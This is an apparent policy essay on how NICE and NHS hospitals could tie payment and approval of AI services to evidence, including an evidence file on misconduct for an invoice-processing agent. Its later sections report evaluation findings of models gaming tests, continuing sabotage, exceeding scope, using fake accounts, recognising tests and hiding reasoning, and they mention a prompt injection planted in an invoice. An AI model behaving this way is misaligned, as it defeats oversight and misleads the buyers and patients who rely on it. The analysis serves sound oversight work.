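An AI service differs from a drug because its developer may replace the underlying model within months and the buyer's staff may quickly come to depend on the service. NICE's early value assessments already let the NHS use some medical software while evidence accumulates, but a general-purpose model changes faster than most medical devices.

A named study is often easier to run for an AI service than for a drug. Suppose 10% of the discharge letters that a hospital's doctors write contain a significant error, and the hospital wants to know whether an AI system reduces this to 7%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 1,350 letters from the doctors and 1,350 from the AI system. A hospital that discharges 100 patients a day could randomly assign each patient to one method and have enough letters in four weeks, though someone would have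 to check the letters for errors. The study would not detect an error that occurs once in 10,000 letters. It would also reveal little about alignment, which requires separate tests.

The deadline has to suit how long the model will be in use. In the formula above, a study's value depends on how many patients remain to be treated after the result. Here it depends on how many letters remain to be written. If the developer replaces the model after six months, a four-week study can guide five months of use, while a one-year study would report on a model that had already been replaced. The condition should therefore apply to the service rather than to one version of the model, or the developer could escape a bad result by releasing an update. The developer would have to announce each replacement, keep the old version available until the study ends, and let the hospital run a shorter test on the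 new one.

A price that falls by default suits AI well, because buyers usually pay by the month or by the amount they use. If the service costs £50,000 a month, the hospital could pay £35,000 and hold back the rest until the letters pass the test. If the deadline passed without a result, the hospital would keep paying the lower price. However, if the hospital buys from a deployer, the penalty affects the developer only if the deployer has a similar clause in its own contract with the developer or can move to another model.

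The hardest term to secure is a workable way for the hospital to stop using the service. After a year, it may have cut the hours doctors spend on letters, connected the service to its patient records and hired staff who have never worked without it. Stopping gets harder each month, which strengthens the case for having waited for evidence before buying. One remedy is to leave a tenth of the wards writing their own letters. If the service would save £100,000 a month across the whole hospital, this costs about £10,000 a month. In return, the hospital keeps a comparison group for testing each new version, and some of its staff still know how to write the letters themselves.

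The hospital can also require the supplier to hand over its data in a form that a competitor could use. Changing AI suppliers may then be much easier than withdrawing a drug that has no substitute. Going back to letters written entirely by doctors would still be hard, so the threat to leave puts less pressure on a supplier when its rivals have the same faults.

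## Value assessment of medical AI

Both regulators and payers already assess some AI, mostly software that analyses medical scans, which regulators treat as a medical device. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None used generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The record so far therefore covers narrow programs, and payers are only beginning to plan for general-purpose ones.

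### Many devices, little evidence of benefit

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate.

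The search found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some, especially those that began after a device went on sale. But Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found much the same in the FDA's summaries for 691 earlier devices. Six summaries reported a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes. More basic testing is common. About 56% of 903 devices had a clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study*. Such a study might check how often a program spots a bleed on stored brain scans.

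Around 96% of AI devices reached the US market through the 510(k) pathway (Kim, 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which usually requires no new trial of benefit. The older device may have entered the market in the same way. Kim thinks the FDA should stop treating AI as a device and either regulate it as a drug or set up a new centre for it. NICE started its assessment of donanemab from the regulator's evidence, but under the present rules a payer often cannot do the same for an AI product.

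An outcome trial is not always necessary. If doctors already know that treating a fracture early helps, it may be enough to show that software finds more fractures and that doctors act on the result. But software can be less accurate in practice than expected. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, as Abulibdeh and colleagues recount. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of 950 AI devices have been recalled, and recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation.

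### What NICE has recommended

In a 2025 conference paper, *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, Leonard, Warttig and Gildea found sixteen NICE guidance documents on products that use AI, eleven published and five in development. Ten of the sixteen restricted the AI to research because the evidence was insufficient. In one of the published documents, NICE declined to recommend software that finds and measures lung nodules on CT scans.

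NICE's own staff report a higher rate of acceptance. In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues counted 27 published evaluations up to 2026, 23 of which recommended early or routine use of at least some of the products. Their count includes smartphone apps and other digital products as well as AI. They also counted by topic rather than by product, so an evaluation that accepts one product and rejects five counts as positive.

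Wong and McArthur's *Learning While Using* examines 12 early assessments that NICE published between June 2025 and June 2026. NICE accepted at least one product in 11 of them, but only 41 of the 89 products overall. It accepted none in the twelfth, which covered AI that helps to read heart ultrasound scans.

The gaps in evidence for medical AI resemble those for drugs. In 15 of the evaluations that Harmala and colleagues reviewed, NICE needed better data on effectiveness because the existing studies lacked a comparison with standard care or were too short.

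### Use first, evidence later

Most of these products went through early-use assessment, NICE's version of conditional coverage for devices and software, which it launched in 2022 as early value assessment. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee considers whether a product could plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it now. The committee needs to be more confident that a product is worth buying if adopting it would involve large costs that the NHS could not recover.

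The committee then has three options. It can allow the NHS to use the product while the company collects more evidence. It can ask for more research first, in which case hospitals may use the product only with money from the company, a research grant or another source outside the core NHS budget. Or it can advise against using the product at all.

NICE, for example, accepted four software products that help staff find broken bones on X-rays, according to pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*. The acceptance lasts two years, and covers two of the products only for patients aged two and over. The makers of all four must confirm each year that they are collecting evidence as planned, or NICE may withdraw its recommendation. A fifth product, Qure.AI's qMSK, needed more research before it could be accepted. NICE expected the software to reduce missed fractures, so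 that fewer patients have to come back. It also noted that the benefit may be smaller where a radiologist reports on the X-ray before the patient goes home. Whether a product is worth buying can therefore depend on the hospital.

Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) describe the first three years of the process in *NICE's early value assessment*. They work at the University of Exeter, in one of the outside groups that prepare these assessments. An assessment takes about six months, including seven weeks for the group to draft its report. The report may have to cover up to 14 products, often from small companies that have never dealt with NICE. When the Exeter group assessed seven digital therapies for depression, it had enough evidence to judge the cost-effectiveness of only three.

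By May 2025 NICE had published 21 early assessments, and 19 of them recommended use with further evidence collection. When Lovell and colleagues published their account that October, evidence collection was not complete for any of the 19, and the researchers expected the first reassessments in 2026.

They doubt the evidence will be good enough. NICE's plans list the outcomes to measure in more detail than similar agreements for drugs, but they set no quality standards. A company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty beyond a greater risk of rejection later. Drug companies have often failed to deliver the data they promised under such agreements. Funding is also limited, with a single round of public money supporting seven research projects.

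Early use also moves the risk of a bad purchase from the company to NHS patients, who lose other care if the product turns out to be worthless. Lovell and colleagues warn that a low-risk product can do as much harm in total as a risky drug if far more people use it. They also say that a quick assessment can identify only very good and very bad buys, but companies try to charge the most that the NHS would pay, so "every carefully priced product will be a borderline case".

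Evidence on medical AI can take years to gather. NICE published an early assessment of AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer in 2023. According to NICE, ministers referred the same use in 2026 for possible adoption across the NHS, but only subject to further evidence.

### Tying the money to the evidence

Under the early-use rules, the NHS may pay for a product from its core budget only while the company is generating the evidence in its plan. The plan should normally resolve the main doubts within three years. This arrangement has some of the features that make a condition enforceable: specific questions, a deadline, and a requirement that the committee consider irreversible costs before the NHS starts paying. But the price does not fall if the early results are poor or the deadline passes.

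A company that suspects its software does not help patients can therefore earn the full price for up to three years, as long as it keeps collecting data. Germany's rule for drugs, which lowers the price when evidence is missing, would give the company much more reason to finish a good study early or drop the product.

American payers often ask for less evidence than NICE does. Medicare has attached evidence conditions to a few products, but Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that US payment policies generally reward FDA clearance whether or not a device improves outcomes. Investors in AI start-ups also look mainly at clearance. A start-up that runs a two-year outcome trial may therefore gain no advantage over rivals that don't. Nobody has tested this argument by comparing AI devices under different payment rules.

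NICE's recommendations have also guaranteed less funding for AI than for drugs. The NHS must fund a drug that NICE recommends, but Lovell and colleagues note that this duty did not apply to products from early assessments. Makers of medical technology also did not have to show cost-effectiveness before selling in the UK. For most medical AI, NICE's assessment has therefore served more as advice to hospitals than as a second requirement developers must meet.

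That began to change in February 2026, when NICE and its partners launched a programme to make selected products eligible for reimbursement and use across the NHS (HTN, *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out*, 2026). Its first topics include AI that highlights suspicious areas on images for pathologists looking for prostate and breast cancer. A favourable assessment could now give a company a national market, which makes good evidence more valuable to the company.

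### An assistant in the patient record

NICE has mostly assessed fixed algorithms and expects general-purpose models to come next, according to the NICE Decision Support Unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*. The unit, at the University of Sheffield, advises NICE on methods. Its report, by Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, draws on 37 studies and policy documents. NICE paid for the report but does not have to follow it.

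Hill and colleagues define frontier AI as AI whose effects depend heavily on how a hospital sets it up, and which can change in important ways after the hospital starts using it. A program that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, answers yes or no, and rarely changes would not normally qualify.

Their main example is an AI assistant built into electronic patient records. In one hospital, it drafts notes that a doctor must review, edit and sign. In another, the same assistant fills in parts of the record, suggests follow-up and starts further steps unless somebody overrides it. A study in the first hospital would therefore reveal little about the risks in the second.

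Even within one hospital, the assistant may change. The supplier can replace the model, and the hospital can rewrite the standing instructions, connect a new source of information or relax a safeguard. Any of these changes could alter the notes, possibly without a new version number. A drug company cannot change a licensed molecule in this way, so NICE has seldom had to ask whether the product it assessed is still the one in use.

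This makes evidence go out of date quickly. If a supplier updates its assistant every month, a three-year study ends 36 updates after it began. Fixed review dates are a poor remedy, since the next important update may arrive the day after a review. NICE also used to promise a review of its drug guidance after a set period, but rarely carried one out.

The comparator is also unclear. Researchers often test an AI system against another algorithm or on old records, while the NHS needs to know how it compares with the way staff work now. This comparison can be hard to make because some doctors already use public chatbots without their employer's approval. Without an official assistant, these doctors may keep using the chatbots, so a study that compares the assistant with doctors who use no AI could overstate the benefit of buying it, though the hospital might still value the better oversight.

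An accurate AI assistant may not help patients. Suppose it saves a doctor five minutes of writing per consultation, but checking its draft takes two. Over 12 consultations, the doctor gains 36 minutes. If the clinic uses that time to see three more patients, waiting times may fall. If the doctor goes home on time instead, patients gain only indirectly, perhaps because fewer doctors resign. And if the assistant's suggestions lead to more scans, another department may lose the time the clinic saved. Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues write in *Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* that badly introduced AI can also increase clinicians' workload, and that automating their work may erode their skills.

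Average accuracy can also hide rare but serious errors. Hill and colleagues describe a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations in which several AI agents took the patient's history, proposed a diagnosis and drafted a treatment plan before a clinician reviewed the case. The AI's recommendations broadly matched the clinicians'. But even if a study of that size found no dangerous errors, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170.

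### Approving a version of the product

Hill and colleagues make 12 recommendations, chiefly that NICE should tie its guidance to a specific version, configuration and use of a product. If NICE approved an AI assistant for drafting notes that doctors must sign, the approval would not cover the same assistant once it could order tests.

Some changes would always trigger a review, such as a new group of patients, more autonomy, a major new connection to other software or weaker safeguards. A review would also follow problems in use, including safety incidents, worse results for some groups of patients or a clear change in costs.

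Hill and colleagues also want each supplier to provide a change plan. The idea comes from the FDA, which lets device makers set out which changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what standards the device must still meet. For the assistant, the plan would state which updates the supplier expects, what checks each must pass and when the supplier will notify NICE. NICE would use the plan to decide when to reassess the product, but would not approve the plan itself.

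The threshold for a review is hard to set. One that is too strict may lead suppliers to make changes quietly to avoid a review, while one that is too loose will miss important changes. Small changes can also add up, as Hill and colleagues point out. Suppose 4% of the assistant's notes contain a significant error when NICE approves it, and each monthly update adds 0.2 percentage points. A rule that requires a review when a single update adds a full percentage point would never apply, even though the error rate would reach 6.4% within a year. If the rule instead compared each update with the approved version, it would require a review after five months.

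Permission to use the assistant can lapse when the product changes, but the supplier's duty to finish its study should not.

Hill and colleagues also judge how easily NICE could adopt each recommendation:

| When NICE could adopt it | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Soon, with existing methods | Justify the comparator; include costs over the product's whole life; assess staff and AI together; disclose the tested use and its limits |
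| After trials of the method | Bind guidance to a version, with review triggers; check that results apply to the NHS; use conditional recommendations with rules for stopping; add a standard checklist |
| In the longer term | Require a detailed specification of the system; require change plans; count the work of buying, securing and maintaining it; build up NICE's own expertise |

NICE can bind its guidance to a configuration only if it has a precise description of that configuration, and it can apply the review triggers only if someone reports the changes. But Hill and colleagues place both the specification and the change plan among the hardest recommendations to achieve. Suppliers do not yet describe their systems consistently, and many build on another company's model, which they cannot inspect or control. NICE would also need more staff who understand the technology and a continuing relationship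 with suppliers after it publishes its guidance.

A hospital could use its contract to require notice of updates, but a supplier that rents its model from a large developer can promise this only if the developer first agrees to provide that notice.

### What the assessments leave out

None of these assessments tests for alignment. NICE's committees ask about accuracy, patient safety, cost and whether a product fits the way staff work. Hill and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the system NICE evaluated and the one hospitals use.

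Some of their recommendations do come close to the subject. They want suppliers of partly autonomous systems to list which tasks the AI performs alone and which actions a person must confirm. They also want safeguards that keep the AI within its approved use, and tests on ambiguous cases with incomplete information. They note that frontier AI may not follow instructions reliably, especially in multi-step tasks. A hospital that followed this advice might well notice if an AI assistant exceeded its authority.

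But it would have no particular reason to check whether the assistant conceals its failures or behaves differently during a test. Suppose the assistant cannot open a patient's allergy record and writes "no known allergies" in the note. An audit of accuracy would count one error, the same as if the assistant had misread the record. A test of alignment would also check whether the assistant had received an error message when the search failed, and whether it usually reports such failures. The result affects what the hospital should do next. Better retrieval software might prevent this error, but an assistant that invents results when a search fails may do the same with blood tests.

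The framework that Hill and colleagues propose omits alignment. This matters little for a program that only marks possible fractures on an X-ray, because it has almost no opportunity to deceive anyone or exceed its authority, but it matters much more for an assistant that can order tests or change records. NICE could add alignment without a new process, for example by requiring a review whenever an update makes such an assistant more likely to act without the required confirmation.

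## What evidence about alignment a buyer could require

A drug company knows what its submission to NICE or the G-BA must contain before it applies. A buyer of AI could draw up a similar list, adding questions about misconduct to the usual questions about benefit and cost. The list would matter most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own and use other software to do so.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an agent to process 5,000 supplier invoices a month. For each one, the agent finds the order and the delivery record, resolves any differences and prepares the payment. If a delivery record is missing, the agent should ask the ward whether the goods arrived, but it could finish sooner by creating the record without asking.

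### An evidence file for one agent

The hospitals could ask every supplier to complete the same seven fields:

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Match invoices to orders and deliveries; prepare payments but never release them |
| Comparator | The present staff and software, and the best rival agent |
| Measure of benefit | Share of invoices handled correctly and on time |
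| Measures of misconduct | How often the agent invents a record, hides a failure, uses access it was not given or avoids an approval |
| Cost of human checking | Minutes a person needs to review each payment, and the share of faults the reviewer misses |
| Uncertainty | Number and variety of trials, and the highest failure rate that fits the results |
| Who ran the tests | The hospitals, the supplier, the model's developer or an outsider, and who paid |

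Comparing an agent with the present staff helps the hospitals decide whether to buy one at all, and comparing it with a rival agent helps them decide which one. The file should also record whether the staff already use chatbots. The misconduct field should include a comparison too, because clerks also sometimes invent records. But an agent's bad habit could affect all 5,000 invoices, rather than just one clerk's share.

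Misconduct also raises the cost of checking. Suppose a clerk takes 12 minutes to process an invoice, at a cost of £5. The agent costs 50p per invoice, a reviewer spends three minutes on its work (£1.25), and staff redo one invoice in ten (50p on average), for a total of £2.25. If the hospitals suspect that the agent invents delivery records, the reviewer has to look up each delivery, and the review takes nine minutes instead of three. The total rises to £4.75, which reduces the saving from £2.75 to 25p per invoice.

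### Measuring benefit

The Remote Labor Index comes close to the kind of test a buyer needs. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

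A buyer can use these scores to estimate how much money an agent would save. Suppose a freelancer charges £500 for a project, an agent's attempt costs £20, and checking whether the attempt is good enough takes £60 worth of someone's time. If it isn't, the buyer hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 41%, trying the agent first saves an average of £125 per project (0.41 × 500 − 80). At 21% it saves £25, and at 2.5% it loses £67.50. These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises bad work.

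Public benchmarks can be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular buyer's work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The choice of standard also mattered, since two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

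The hospitals could copy this method with a few hundred past invoices, including some awkward ones. The graders should be people who do not know which results came from the agent. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model would make a poor judge.

Graders should also look at how the agent got its results, because cheating can raise its ability score. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its old test records for cheating and published examples in December 2025. In one test, models had to repair 498 real software faults. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or writing special rules for the test cases, and OpenAI's o3 passed two after looking up how somebody else had repaired the fault. In another test, GPT-4o had to stall a server by exploiting a specific flaw. It flooded the server with random data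 instead, and the automatic grader accepted this. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most tests, but attempts were much more common.

### Measuring misconduct

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so if the invoice agent creates a missing delivery record, the hospitals can count that as cheating without determining why it did so.

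In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's two models differed so widely that a buyer cannot judge a model by its developer. A buyer also cannot assume that a model that performs better on tasks will cheat less, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Fable 5.2 but did worse on Epoch's tasks.

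The averages don't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The hospitals could perhaps avoid the first model's weakness by keeping it away from one kind of task, but they would have to watch the second model on every kind of task. They would need the results for each scenario, and for scenarios that resemble invoice work. The tracker also compares models only with one another, and Gray Swan both designed and ran the tests.

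AISI found that every model it checked attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training strongly affect how often it cheats. If so, developers can reduce cheating, and buyers could give them a reason to do so by demanding it.

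Another kind of test starts a model partway through sabotage and records whether it continues. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the models began sabotaging research unprompted. A supplier that reported only the unprompted result would give a much better impression than one that reported both, so the file has to describe how each test began.

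The evidence also has to describe how the testers detected misconduct. AISI used another AI model to review the records and warns that this review may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and did not always prevent it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.

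Records of what an agent did are more useful than its own account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a register called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of its cases, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived somebody, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The hospitals should therefore insist on complete logs of the agent's actions, stored where the agent cannot change them.

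### What clean tests can establish about rare failures

A short test will usually expose a common failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in one AISI cybersecurity test, the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The test conditions included open internet access and no cyber safeguards. The result suggests a true rate somewhere between 11% and 35% under those conditions, and even 11% would worry most buyers.

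Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If an agent fails at a true rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result counts as strong evidence against any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. For the hospitals' 60,000 invoices a year, it works out as follows:

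| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 600 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | One every 17 years or so |

If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospitals would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. If each trial costs £2 to run and check, 3,000 trials cost £6,000 and three million cost £6 million.

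No hospital would spend £6 million to rule out a failure it expects once in 17 years. But a developer whose agents perform a billion tasks a year would have 1,000 such failures each year, and some would harm people who aren't its customers. Since no single customer has reason to buy the evidence, the developer or all its customers together would have to pay for it.

A buyer can also accept weaker evidence if it limits the damage the agent can do. If the agent can pay up to £1,000 without approval and fails on 1 in 1,000 invoices, the expected loss is at most £1 per invoice. With no limit, one false payment of £500,000 could cost more than the agent saves in years.

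The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A tester could reach 3,000 trials by running 25 scenarios 120 times each. If the agent behaves much the same way whenever it meets a given scenario, the test is closer to 25 observations than to 3,000, and finding no failures would rule out only a failure rate above about 11% of scenarios. The hospitals also need twice as many trials to rule out the same failure rate if the reviewers catch only half of the failures.

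The formula also does not apply when people are trying to make the agent fail. In a month-long public contest, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 AI models, and 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). This success rate of about 3% does not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because attackers look for what works and then repeat it. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction to the agent in an invoice, and would need only one wording that worked.

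Developers have far more records than any buyer could collect. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. After these cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar ones. This wider search found no other cases as serious except a fourth that Anthropic had already found while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set containing the fourth case.

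A developer that reports a failure rate from its logs should count only the occasions on which the failure was possible. The four failures here should not be divided by all 481 million transcripts, because a model with no internet connection could not have broken into an outside system. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look.

### Why a good score may mislead

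An agent may behave better when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same were true of 3,000 clean trials with the invoice agent, only 120 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Those 120 would rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 40. This is the pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would.

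Experts can disagree about why a model's test results improved. In the test where Mythos 5 exceeded its scope, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A buyer could not tell which explanation is right by comparing the old and new scores.

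Buyers may not be able to rely on a model's written reasoning as evidence of alignment for much longer. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

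More realistic tests give buyers better evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use, and reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. Buyers have an advantage in building such tests because they control the real work. The hospitals could add a few false invoices to each day's batch, some with missing delivery records, and see what the agent does.

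Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the measure without improving the behaviour it stands for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls this risk "Goodharting", after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including the exposure of models' written reasoning to grading during training. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. The hospitals could not detect this from the agent's work. They could keep some of their tests private and replace them often, so that no developer could train on them.

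Selective reporting can make even a properly run test misleading. If an agent cheats in 5% of runs, a test of 50 runs has an 8% chance of finding no cheating. A supplier that runs ten such tests has a 55% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it can publish while leaving out the other nine. German assessors reduce this problem for drugs by making companies search trial registries for unpublished studies. An AI supplier could likewise announce each test to the buyer before running it and then report every result.

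The buyer cares about misconduct in use, so a score for cheating in tests is a surrogate endpoint. In one way it is a worse surrogate than those in drug trials, because an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested. Amyloid was a misleading guide to Alzheimer's disease, but the amount in a patient's brain did not change because a doctor was scanning for it.

The AI surrogate is better in another way, because a buyer can check it fairly quickly. The hospitals could try several agents, record how often each cheats in tests, and then audit a sample of its live work for invented records and hidden failures. If the agents that cheat least in tests are no more honest than the others in live work, the hospitals should stop using the test.

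### What deeper access adds

Someone with access to a developer's records could answer questions that outside testing cannot, such as how many tests the developer ran, whether its training data resembled those tests, and how much misconduct its monitors miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors do this for the most capable models. The auditors would use confidential information, without publishing it, to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

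They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a minimum for all leading developers, and suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole as well as its models. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out that the company was deceiving it about something important.

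An audit at the levels now available therefore reduces the buyer's reliance on the developer but does not end it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want those conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. That fits the proposal to tie NICE's guidance to one version of a product. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence.

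METR's reviews of Anthropic are an early example of such scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the worst outcomes. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

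METR published its assessment of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

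A buyer who read only the headline would not learn why the risk is judged low. If it is low because the models are not yet capable of great harm, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The review also concerns catastrophes, so the hospitals could not learn from it how often an agent will invent a delivery record.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a confidential version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and it rested on that one document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither.

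Reviewers have since gained much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would see nearly as much as Anthropic's own employees do. It said it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. In November, METR used non-public data to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and state what kind of evidence was missing. Deeper access can therefore give a buyer a better-informed assessment that is harder for the buyer to check.

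The verdict is then only as reliable as the reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties might make a reviewer lenient, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. METR found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

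The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can see only what Anthropic agrees to show it. A large enough customer could change this by refusing to buy from any developer that does not admit auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest other protections, including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

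### What the hospitals can check and what they must trust

For the invoice agent, the division would look roughly like this:

| Claim in the file | What the hospitals can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does better than present staff | Nearly all of it, by assigning invoices at random to staff or agent | That the supplier does not change the model unannounced |
| It rarely invents records | Failure rates down to about 1 in 1,000, from planted invoices and audits | Any claim about rarer failures |
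| It behaves the same when unobserved | Its conduct in live work | That it does not recognise planted invoices |
| Nobody trained it to pass the tests | Its results on new, private tests | The developer's account of its training data and methods |
| The file contains every relevant result | Whether the supplier reported each test it announced | That nobody ran other tests and withheld them |
| The developer's monitoring works | Very little | The word of the developer or an auditor |

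The hospitals can check most claims about benefit and common misconduct, but few about rare failures or how the developer trained the model. An audit helps most with the last three rows. The hospitals could ask the auditor specific questions, such as whether the developer's training data included tests like the ones in the file, and reject any answer that did not state its level of assurance.

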